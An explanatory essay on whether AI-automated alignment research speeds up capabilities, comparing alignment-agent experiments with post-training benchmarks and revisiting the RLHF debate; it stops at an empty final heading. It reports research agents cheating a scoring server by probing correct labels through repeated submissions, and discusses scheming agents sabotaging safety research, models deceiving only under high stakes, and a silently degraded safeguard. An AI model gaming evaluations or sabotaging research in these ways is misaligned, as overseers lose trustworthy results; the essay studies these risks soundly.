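# Can automated alignment research be kept from accelerating AI capabilities?

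## What is automated alignment research, and how could it speed up capabilities?

Automated alignment research is research on AI alignment done by AI systems. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and of checking that they do. Researchers distinguish it from capabilities, which are what a model can do, such as mathematics, coding or research, regardless of the purpose. A model can have strong capabilities and still have an alignment problem, for example if it writes excellent code but reports an unfinished task as done. A capability spillover is a gain in capabilities that comes from work aimed at alignment.

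Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, which gives it a lot of knowledge but does not make it answer questions reliably. Post-training then uses examples of good answers, human ratings and rewards for completed tasks to turn it into a usable assistant or agent. Much alignment work happens in post-training, where it is hard to separate from capabilities work. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that one of the two main alignment methods in use is to reward aligned behaviour inside the same reinforcement learning (training by reward) that teaches a model to reach its goals.

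An AI agent is a model that can use tools to read files and run programs, look at the results and decide what to try next. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an agent that proposes alignment methods, runs the experiments and reports the results.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a working example from April of that year. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a workspace each, a shared forum, storage for code and a server that would score their ideas. Their problem was how a weak model can best teach a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

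PGR = (trained strong model's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak teacher's score)

A PGR of 0 means the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached its ceiling. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days on the problem. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, which cost about $18,000. Anthropic had picked a problem unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective score to improve. The winning method also gave no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. Still, the agents chose their own ideas and tested them without a person directing each step.

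### From a 2022 proposal to working agents

OpenAI made automated alignment research central to its safety strategy in August 2022. Its *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike and two colleagues, lists three pillars: training models on human feedback, training models to help people evaluate AI output, and training models to do alignment research. Leike and his colleagues knew of no alignment solution that would keep working as models grew without limit, and they thought people would struggle to find one. They proposed instead to build a system that could make faster progress on the problem than people can. Human researchers would shift from producing alignment research to reviewing it, which the plan assumes is much easier.

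Leike (2022) added detail to the plan that December in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He described the automated researcher as a "minimal viable product" that would need to be aligned only enough for this narrow job. It would not need an internet connection, long-term memory or goals of its own.

The following summer, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to pursue this plan, led by Leike and OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever. The team would get a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured up to then and have four years to solve the alignment of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). It aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then run at very large scale. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and Leike moved to Anthropic, but researchers continued to pursue the idea.

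The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up work on capabilities. In the other, AI that people can use safely speeds up safety work. Carlsmith is most scared of a scenario where the capability loop takes off while safety work still depends on people, who are few and work slowly. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports for *Fortune* that many safety experts share this fear, because nobody knows whether alignment would keep up if AI systems came to build their own successors with little human help, a process called recursive self-improvement.

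*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, sketches the handover of alignment research to AI as a process that repeats with each generation of agents. Many copies of a developer's current agent, Agent N, work with human researchers to find ways to align a more capable successor, Agent N+1. They then produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability, given all the evidence, that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that has to assess Agent N+2.

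The chain works only if Agent 0 is not scheming and each step is small enough for an agent to align its successor. Early on, people choose the research targets and put together the safety assessment themselves. In later generations, the agents invent the research directions and metrics, and people act more like a funder reading grantees' reports.

Bowkis and colleagues assume that each agent is more capable than the last. Someone or something has to produce that increase in capability, and Agent N is an obvious candidate.

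Their own concern is that automated research may be wrong, because agents with no wish to deceive can still produce convincing safety assessments that contain errors no reviewer catches. A separate danger is that a scheming agent sabotages the research on purpose. Capability spillover would remain a problem even if every agent were honest and every result correct.

### Three routes to a spillover

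An agent that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too. Leike raised this objection to his own plan for automating alignment research in 2022. Most of his team's daily work was ordinary machine learning: looking at data, writing code, training models, and reading plots. To automate that work, OpenAI would in effect have to build a general machine-learning researcher, which someone could then use for capabilities research.

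OpenAI now presents the overlap between alignment and capabilities research as an advantage. *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company wants an automated researcher to advance both deep learning and alignment, and that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." OpenAI reports having reached an earlier milestone, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The agents are not yet independent, since more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's figures cover the whole research organisation and don't distinguish a separate kind of agent for safety.

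A training technique developed for alignment may also improve a model's performance. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and named the result InstructGPT. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a pretrained model 100 times larger, even though the extra training used less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

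Whether that counts as a gain in capabilities is debatable. A preference score measures which answers people like, not how hard a problem the model can solve, and some customers found InstructGPT less creative than the raw model. The commercial effect is harder to dispute. Pachocki calls the technique key to training early AI assistants, and an example of alignment progress being "very intertwined" with general AI progress. He thinks capabilities research has helped alignment too, since researchers can monitor a model's written-out reasoning for signs of misbehaviour only because capabilities research produced models that reason that way.

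Alignment projects produce experiment software, test environments and evaluations that other people can optimise against for their own ends. Anthropic published the code and datasets from its April experiment, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) did the same for a larger successor that August. In this kind of software, agents propose a training method, score the result, share what they learned and try again. Very little in that loop depends on the score measuring safety. A team that swapped in a mathematics benchmark would have a good part of an automated capabilities lab, although it would still need the computing power and a benchmark worth improving on.

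OpenAI's account of how it improves its models shows why such tools matter. Researchers have to design an improvement, write evaluations for it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and misaligned behaviour during training, and merge what works into a main training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole process. Alignment teams routinely produce evaluations and detectors of misbehaviour, so their work contributes to the same process.

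A safety tool can speed up capabilities even without improving any model's skills. Pachocki expects AI progress to be limited more and more by how far developers can trust their monitoring. If he is right, a better monitor would let a developer that had slowed down out of caution go faster. That may be a good outcome, since the developer was cautious because it lacked such a monitor. But it is still acceleration, and testing the model's performance before and after would not detect it.

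### What "kept from accelerating" could mean

People who ask whether alignment research can avoid speeding up capabilities may have one of three standards in mind, and the answer depends on which one.

The strictest standard allows no capability gain at all. InstructGPT fails it on any ordinary view of what makes a model useful. Many methods that help a model understand what its user wants would also fail, because a model that understands a request will usually do the task better. Some work might pass, such as a technique that only makes a model refuse dangerous requests. But applied to the whole field, this standard would exclude much of what alignment researchers do. It would also rule out any agent able to do the research, because the agent would itself be a capability gain.

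A looser standard is differential progress, under which capabilities may rise as long as safety rises by more. Leike applied this standard when he conceded that automation would be hard to steer so that it "differentially accelerates alignment over capabilities". He suggested that researchers could aim the agents at the tasks that help alignment most, such as clarifying the field's basic concepts, which are less settled than those of machine learning in general. He also suggested that once computing power could substitute for scarce researchers, a developer whose alignment methods were falling short could move more of its chips to alignment.

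The second suggestion relies on chips being easy to reassign, and OpenAI has since published some evidence that they are. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its new Astra model over security concerns. Within the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Easy reassignment helps alignment only if the people in charge choose to move chips to it, and in this case the chips moved to training other models. OpenAI does not say how much of that training, if any, was alignment work.

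By default, research agents that do best with a clear score will also tend to help capabilities more than alignment. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, check it against a benchmark and adjust, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. Alignment researchers care most about how a powerful model behaves when it could do real harm, but they cannot safely observe this and have to infer it from indirect tests.

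The third standard, a counterfactual one, allows any capability gain that would have happened anyway at about the same time. Leike used it in one of his replies to the objection, arguing that other people will automate machine-learning research as soon as they can, whatever alignment researchers do. Carlsmith similarly argues that so many resources go directly into frontier capabilities that safety-motivated work adds little at the margin, and that a meaningful safety benefit should easily outweigh that contribution.

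This argument is strong for a small team outside the big developers. It is weaker for the developers themselves, because they are the "other people" in Leike's reply, and each can justify its work by saying the others would do it anyway. Automation also weakens Carlsmith's argument, which assumes a modest number of alignment researchers alongside a huge commercial effort. In 2023, Leike and Sutskever announced a plan to run automated alignment researchers on vast amounts of computing power, and at that scale their incidental contributions to capabilities would no longer be marginal.

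Even if someone would have found a method eventually, alignment work that brought it forward by two years took away two years in which people could have prepared. InstructGPT fails the counterfactual standard if OpenAI's alignment team gave the industry a head start, rather than doing what another laboratory was about to do. We can only guess which is true, because we don't know what competitors would have done.

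## Are the AI systems that do alignment research different from those that improve capabilities?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the same AI systems do alignment research and improve capabilities. Claude Opus 4.8, the model used in Anthropic's August experiment in automated alignment research, is also on the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a benchmark for agents that improve other models' capabilities. In both cases the agent gets a small model and a GPU (the kind of chip that trains AI models) and decides how to raise a score, and the main difference is what that score measures.

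### Agents that reduce alignment failures

For the August study, Chen and colleagues picked ten alignment failures that researchers already know how to measure. The ten include sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, power seeking, and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document the model is reading). For each failure, they chose three to five public benchmarks and a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that still had plenty of room to improve.

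The agents then worked through a loop:

1. Four copies of a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, search the literature and write a shared survey. Each entry has enough detail for a reader to reproduce the method.
2. Five copies of Opus 4.8 start work in parallel. Each one reads the survey and the leaderboard, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its favourite as a short paper with no results in it.
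3. Another copy of Opus 4.8 reads the code before anything runs. It rejects methods that train on benchmark data or copy the answers of a stronger model. A second monitor checks that the paper matches the code.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model on questions the agents cannot see, and throws out methods that make it significantly worse at general tasks.
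6. The score and the code go onto a shared leaderboard and forum, where the other agents can copy and extend them. The agent then begins again, with a file of notes on what it has tried.

This goes on for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising. The score on each benchmark is the share of the available headroom that a method closes:

headroom closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) ÷ (perfect score − untrained model's score)

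The formula resembles the PGR from Anthropic's April experiment, with a perfect score as the ceiling. Chen and colleagues combine the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method scores zero overall unless it improves on every benchmark.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, and the leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model on that benchmark in all ten cases. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly held up under Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. Petri is the stricter test because Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to take forward.

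Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a training method, which the team then implemented. On all seven failures that the humans worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours of searching to do so.

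This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers. The humans had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and is partly luck, because the scores are noisy. The scoring was also harsh on first drafts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the headroom and the humans closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Both methods shared a central idea, which was to train the model to give the same answer with or without pressure.

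The agents have a clear advantage in volume because each costs about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour. Human guidance didn't seem to add much, since 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues also had one model align a slightly stronger one, which is closer to what a developer would want. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, with all of its alignment training, closes 72%.

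That result is striking for so little data, but it somewhat overstates what Sonnet 5 achieved. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri audit that produced the 65%, and the audit covers ten failures. Anthropic's production training has to address a wider range of problems, such as political bias. Sonnet 5 also had a narrower job than the agents in the main study, since it could write training data but couldn't change the training method.

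### Agents that improve capabilities

Five months earlier, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) had given agents a very similar job. Each agent gets a model that has only been pretrained, one benchmark on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours on one GPU. The study uses four models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks, which cover school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding, tool use, graduate-level science, creative writing and health advice. Agents get no starter code or training data. They may not train on the test questions or submit a different model, and an AI judge checks for violations.

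In the first published results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the versions that their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. Progress had already been quick, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored only 9.9%.

Agents did best on the tool use benchmark, where the task is to call a software function with exactly the right inputs. One agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's post-trained version scores 67%. Unlike Google, which was trying to make a model that is good at many things, the agent only needed the model to be good at this task.

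Part of the improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because untrained models often fail these tests by not answering in the expected format. Rank and colleagues found that adding a few worked examples to the prompt, with no training, raises the untrained models' score from 7.5% to 18.1%. An agent that reaches 23.2% is therefore 15.7 points above the original score but only 5.1 points above the score with examples.

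Newer agents score well above that level. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper from Chinese universities and Alibaba, reports scores of 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its own system reaches 39.0% with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which scores 31.7% in Anthropic's standard agent software.

TrainExplorer gets the extra points in two ways. At the start of a run, a planning agent picks candidate strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers. The system then changes one part of the training recipe at a time, which makes it clear what caused a change in the score. In tests on the smallest of the four models, removing the planning step lowered the score by 5.3 points, and removing the one-change rule lowered it by 3.6. The planning step closely resembles the literature survey in the alignment study, which also seemed to help the agents.

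Other groups train a model specifically for the job. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, built 281 practice tasks, recorded stronger models attempting them, and kept 324 good sessions as training material. A 35-billion-parameter model trained on these sessions rose from 13.1% to 30.0% on PostTrainBench, level with GLM-5.2 and slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 in the same set-up. Before this training, the model completed at least one training run in only 15 of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with all 28 afterwards.

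The same approach also helped a stronger model. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-5.3 on 350 recorded sessions, excluding the agents' poor decisions from what it learned to imitate, and its score rose from 36.6 to 48.2. They used six tasks instead of seven, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 51.1% for the developers' own versions.

All of these systems still produce a specialist model for each benchmark, which falls short of what a developer needs. *Athanor* (2026), a paper on another such system, describes an early attempt to address this, a competition called RSI Arena in which ten agents each post-train the same 30-billion-parameter model. The competition then ranks the resulting models by human preference.

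### How much the two jobs have in common

| | Alignment study (Chen and colleagues) | PostTrainBench (Rank and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 working together | One agent at a time, from many developers, including Opus 4.8 |
| Model to train | Open-weight, 2 to 7 billion parameters, already post-trained | Open-weight, 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, fresh from pretraining |
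| Score to raise | Three to five benchmarks for one alignment failure | One benchmark for one skill |
| Time | Up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training per method | Ten hours in total |
| Hardware | One GPU per method | One GPU |
| Access to earlier research | Web search and a shared survey | Web search |
| Learning from a stronger model's answers | Forbidden | Allowed, if the stronger model runs locally |
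| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Score must not fall significantly | One of the seven scores to raise |

Both experiments use GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. PostTrainBench agents try to raise a model's score on it. In the alignment study, the evaluator measures that score for every submission to check that it hasn't collapsed. Anthropic's published software therefore already computes one of the scores that a capabilities team would want to maximise.

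The difference in starting models is more substantial. Someone who post-trains a raw model has to teach it to answer questions, while the alignment agents adjust a model that already answers them. The rule on stronger models also matters, because the alignment agents couldn't import good behaviour from them and had to find a training method that worked by itself.

The methods overlap too. Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' 1,601 proposals by training method and found that 56% used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Another 28% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers to the same question, and 14% used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers. For sycophancy, self-distillation meant collecting the answers the model gives when nobody is pushing it towards a wrong one, then training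 it to give the same answers under pressure.

All three methods are general-purpose. In one PostTrainBench run that Rank and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 used supervised fine-tuning to raise a model's score on a coding test from 0% to 37.3%. The alignment agents' most common addition, found in 63% of proposals, was also general-purpose. It was meant to keep the model close to its original state so that it wouldn't lose other skills, a problem for anyone who trains a model for a narrow purpose.

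Some of the work was more specific to alignment. Agents working on jailbreaks, where a user disguises a harmful request to get past a model's defences, often edited the pattern of internal activity that controls whether the model refuses. This technique has other uses, but strengthening a model's tendency to refuse doesn't help it write better code.

One follow-up experiment suggests that most of the improvement came from the general-purpose part, at least for sycophancy. When Chen and colleagues limited the agents to supervised fine-tuning but let them build whatever training data they liked, the best method closed 4.5% of the headroom. Allowing self-distillation raised that to 18.7%, and lifting all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. The experiment covered only one failure on one small model, but if the result is typical, the agents succeeded more by finding a good way to train than by knowing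 a lot about sycophancy.

Agents in both settings also have the weakness of settling on one approach early. On sycophancy, 98% of the alignment agents' proposals were versions of a single published technique, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation. On the capabilities side, *TrainExplorer* found that GLM-5.2 in the standard software changed its training objective or data source from one run to the next 9.5% of the time. The team of agents in *Athanor* similarly converged on one body of training data.

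### Could an agent be good at alignment research alone?

Today's agents may do both jobs only because nobody has tried to separate the two. A developer could train an agent only on alignment tasks, and it might become good at removing sycophancy from models but poor at teaching them mathematics.

The closest evidence comes from RSI-Dojo, because safety is the second-largest category of its practice tasks, at 14.6%. Gao and colleagues tested the trained model only on capability benchmarks and didn't isolate the effect of the safety tasks, which could be large or zero. But most of what the model learned isn't specific to any subject. It learned to set up the signal that ends a model's output, to choose suitable datasets, and to study failed answers before changing the recipe. An agent needs the same skills to train away an alignment failure.

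Zheng and colleagues labelled about 90,000 decisions that agents made while training models. Of these, 38% involved evaluating and diagnosing results, and 27% involved preparing data. None of the seven task categories was about safety, yet this breakdown also fairly describes how the alignment agents spent their time.

Some evidence points to specialisation. The RSI-Dojo model did well on school mathematics, science and health, which its practice tasks covered thoroughly. It was weaker on competition mathematics, where so few practice sessions had succeeded that it had little to learn from. So an agent that practised only on alignment tasks would probably be somewhat worse at capabilities work than one that practised on both. But it would still start as a general model, and Opus 4.8 can already do either job with different instructions and software.

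Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests this directly, though one would not be hard to design. Researchers could give a range of agents the same models and GPU time, and ask for a safety improvement in half the runs and a capability improvement in the other half. If the agents ranked in the same order on both, that would suggest a single underlying skill. A more ambitious version would train two copies of one model, one on safety tasks and the other on capability tasks, and test both copies on both kinds of work.

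Another option is to leave the agent's abilities alone and stop it from using them for capabilities work. Anthropic did something like this in June 2026 with its new model Claude Fable 5. According to the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic added measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development", such as work on pretraining, large-scale training infrastructure or chip design (quoted in Willison, 2026). Its stated reason was that recent models can speed up their own development, and it did not want to help the developers most willing to break its terms of service.

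The restriction depended on a classifier, a separate program that looks for requests of this kind. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* explains that when the classifier found one, Fable's help got worse without notice to the user. Under Anthropic's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, a weaker model takes over and the user finds out, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*.

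Fable shows that a developer can limit a model's help with some capabilities work without reducing its ability to do it. It is less clear that the method could separate alignment research from capabilities research. Pretraining and chip design are easy to tell apart from an attempt to reduce sycophancy, but post-training a small model for mathematics is not. Gao and colleagues describe published PostTrainBench runs by Fable 5, so either the safeguard didn't cover this kind of work or the benchmark's organisers had special access. A silent safeguard could also mislead researchers. If the classifier flagged an alignment experiment by mistake, the researcher would see a bad result and might blame the idea being tested.

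### Why automation may favour capabilities

Even if the same agents can do both kinds of research, they may not speed up both equally, because alignment researchers have to rely on indirect tests, or proxies, more than capabilities researchers do. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. For example, writing the code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what the experiment implies about a much more powerful model is fuzzy. Both fields include each kind, but Bowkis and colleagues think alignment has more of the fuzzy kind.

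People often misjudge what such results mean. In most sciences this is tolerable, because a wrong conclusion tends to come to light when later experiments fail. In alignment, the mistake could come to light when a dangerous model is released.

The August study shows that a proxy can be misleading. In one test, Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but only 2.0% and −11.9% on two others for the same failure, so the model got worse on one of them. In another test, they ran Petri audits on methods for reducing deception from different places on the leaderboard. The method near the bottom had a positive score on the benchmarks but made the model more deceptive than no training did. The top method did no better in the audit than one from the middle.

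Capability benchmarks have similar problems. An agent can raise a model's tool-use score to 89% without making it a better assistant, and a high score in mathematics may not carry over to other kinds of reasoning. But overstated capabilities are easier to discover than alignment failures. A developer that releases a model with overstated coding skills will soon hear from its customers, whereas a model that deceives people only when the stakes are high could pass every test and satisfy customers for a long time.

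When an alignment failure has good benchmarks, agents don't appear to find it harder to work on than a capability. Opus 4.8 closed about 27% of the gap to a perfect score on PostTrainBench, while agents in the alignment study closed 26% to 96%. The comparison is rough, because the alignment agents worked in teams and for longer, and because a perfect score in competition mathematics is unrealistic for a model with 4 billion parameters. But it suggests that any advantage for capabilities research comes from how much of the work researchers can measure, and that better alignment benchmarks would reduce that advantage.

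Some of the gap would remain because good measurements can be slow. Chen and colleagues' agents could try well over a hundred ideas per failure because each idea took half an hour to train and the benchmarks were quick to run. More serious failures may appear only after a model has worked alone for days, and a researcher might need many such runs to see one. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving under these conditions, but possibly more slowly than capabilities. A developer that assigned its agents to whatever was progressing fastest would then have most of them working on capabilities, even if nobody had decided that capabilities mattered more.

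## Do alignment methods make models more capable?

Some alignment methods make models much better at particular tasks, while others have no effect or make them slightly worse. The large gains come mainly from methods that improve the feedback a model learns from. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-documented example, and people who work on AI safety still disagree about whether developing it was a mistake.

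### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model gives several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors rank them. A separate "reward model" learns to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
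3. The main model answers another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the main model so that its scores go up.

Raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, so good prompting could make up some of the difference. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Most of the improvement probably came from drawing out abilities that GPT-3 already had from pretraining.

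Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They used the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to give the same improvement. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, they estimated a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, over 130 on some other language benchmarks, and none on many others. They worked from other people's published results and have little confidence in any single estimate, but the differences between tasks are too large to be explained by their method.

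### Was RLHF worth it?

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with the same methods as InstructGPT apart from slight differences in data collection. Two months later Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He says he always saw RLHF as a first step and was more interested in methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer. Those methods also need a model to learn from expensive human judgments, which most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought was impractical. A working version of RLHF would show that it was possible and let researchers see how RLHF failed.

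Christiano thought RLHF's effect on capabilities was small. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that commercial developers would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also saw a downside to holding RLHF back, because people would underestimate models' abilities for longer and progress would then be more abrupt when they found out. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

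Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed strongly in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. He also doubted that others were about to do the same, because the only other laboratory with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He and Habryka disagreed less about the numbers than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added 2% to 5% to it. Christiano estimated that without the ChatGPT release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka thought the extra money was probably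 three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, since more of it would go directly into building more general AI.

Two comparisons bear on how much RLHF itself contributed:

- OpenAI had trained one GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, to imitate highly rated answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might have changed the data or other parts of the training at the same time.
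- Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also called Sydney, was hostile to some users when it came out in February 2023. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and called it "economically unviable". His information about the training was another forum user's guess.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF. Both are consistent with RLHF having made a good commercial chatbot possible somewhat sooner, but we can't estimate from them how much sooner.

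One commenter told Christiano that his work on RLHF had done nothing for safety if other people would have developed it anyway, and had sped up capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, matters a lot. This is a fair reply, but if getting RLHF early was valuable for alignment research, it also had some effect on capabilities, and the question is which effect was larger.

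Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, makes a more general criticism in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He argues that RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the media to accept, and that its success helped start a race towards artificial superintelligence (ASI). This argument doesn't depend on RLHF having made the model smarter. Nielsen expects later alignment techniques to have the same effect, because each will make a more powerful system acceptable as a product.

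Nielsen also sees less benefit in alignment research. He thinks the main danger of superintelligence is that it would make very destructive technologies easy to develop, whether or not people remained in control of it. Someone could adapt the techniques behind a well-behaved assistant to build one that helps with weapons. So a reader who worries mostly about losing control of AI might accept a few weeks' acceleration in return for better control, but for a reader who shares Nielsen's view, better control wouldn't solve the main problem. Nielsen doesn't estimate the acceleration, and the few estimates that exist are guesses.

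Developers adopted RLHF long ago, so the decision Christiano was defending is no longer open. The same question now arises for methods meant to replace RLHF when people can no longer judge a model's answers.

### A safety score that measures performance

RLHF works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In April 2026, Anthropic ran an experiment on what to do when people can't, in which agents looked for better ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one.

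In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters as the teacher and a newer Qwen model with 4 billion as the student. The main task was to pick which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The student had to learn this from the teacher's labels, which were often wrong. Wen and colleagues also trained the student on correct labels to find out how well it could do at best.

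Every quantity in the formula for the performance gap recovered (PGR) is therefore a score on the task. Once the two models are chosen, the teacher's score and the student's ceiling are fixed, so PGR can rise only if the student becomes more accurate. If, for example, the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student's ceiling is 80%, the two human researchers' PGR of 0.23 would mean a student that is right 64.6% of the time, and the agents' 0.97 would mean 79.4%. Success at this alignment problem is, by construction, a gain in usable capability. It is an extreme case of a more common pattern, in which safety scores rise as models become more capable.

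The student can't do better than it would with correct labels, which limits the gain. A capabilities team would use correct labels where they are available, so weak-to-strong methods would be most valuable on tasks where nobody can provide reliable labels. Some of those tasks are important for capabilities. Anthropic suggests that it could use better weak-to-strong methods to train Claude to scope research projects, which would make Claude a better alignment researcher and very likely a better researcher in general. The reward model in RLHF also picks the better of two answers, so a method that worked well on this task could help a developer train an assistant with cheaper feedback.

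The human researchers had tuned four published methods. The agents worked for about 800 hours in total, at $22 an hour. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of each training example. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, but they still reached nearly three times the human score.

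Many of their methods involved deciding which of the teacher's labels to trust. One, which reached a PGR of 0.75, checked whether each label fitted the way the student already grouped similar examples, and kept only the half that fitted best. Another, which reached 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that separated right answers from wrong ones, then gave more weight to labels that agreed with that pattern.

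The agents also cheated in ways that Wen and colleagues had not predicted. The scoring server accepted unlimited submissions, so an agent could work out the correct label for a question by changing its answer and seeing whether the score went up. On mathematics problems, one agent ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer, which was usually right. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see if it worked. Anthropic disqualified these entries. Even without cheating, agents with unlimited submissions were in effect practising on the test, so their success on other tasks is better evidence than the 0.97.

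The results were mixed. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. This method relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

The production test on Claude Sonnet 4, which found no significant improvement, may not have used the best method. The company's announcement calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example and corrects the labels accordingly. In the production test, the score rose by only half a point. Wen and colleagues think this may be because they tried only one simple way of getting the model's own opinion, which the corrections depended on. A method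 that fails on this measure shows neither an alignment gain nor a capability gain, so the experiment has not yet produced a spillover in a frontier model.

### Checking each step of the reasoning

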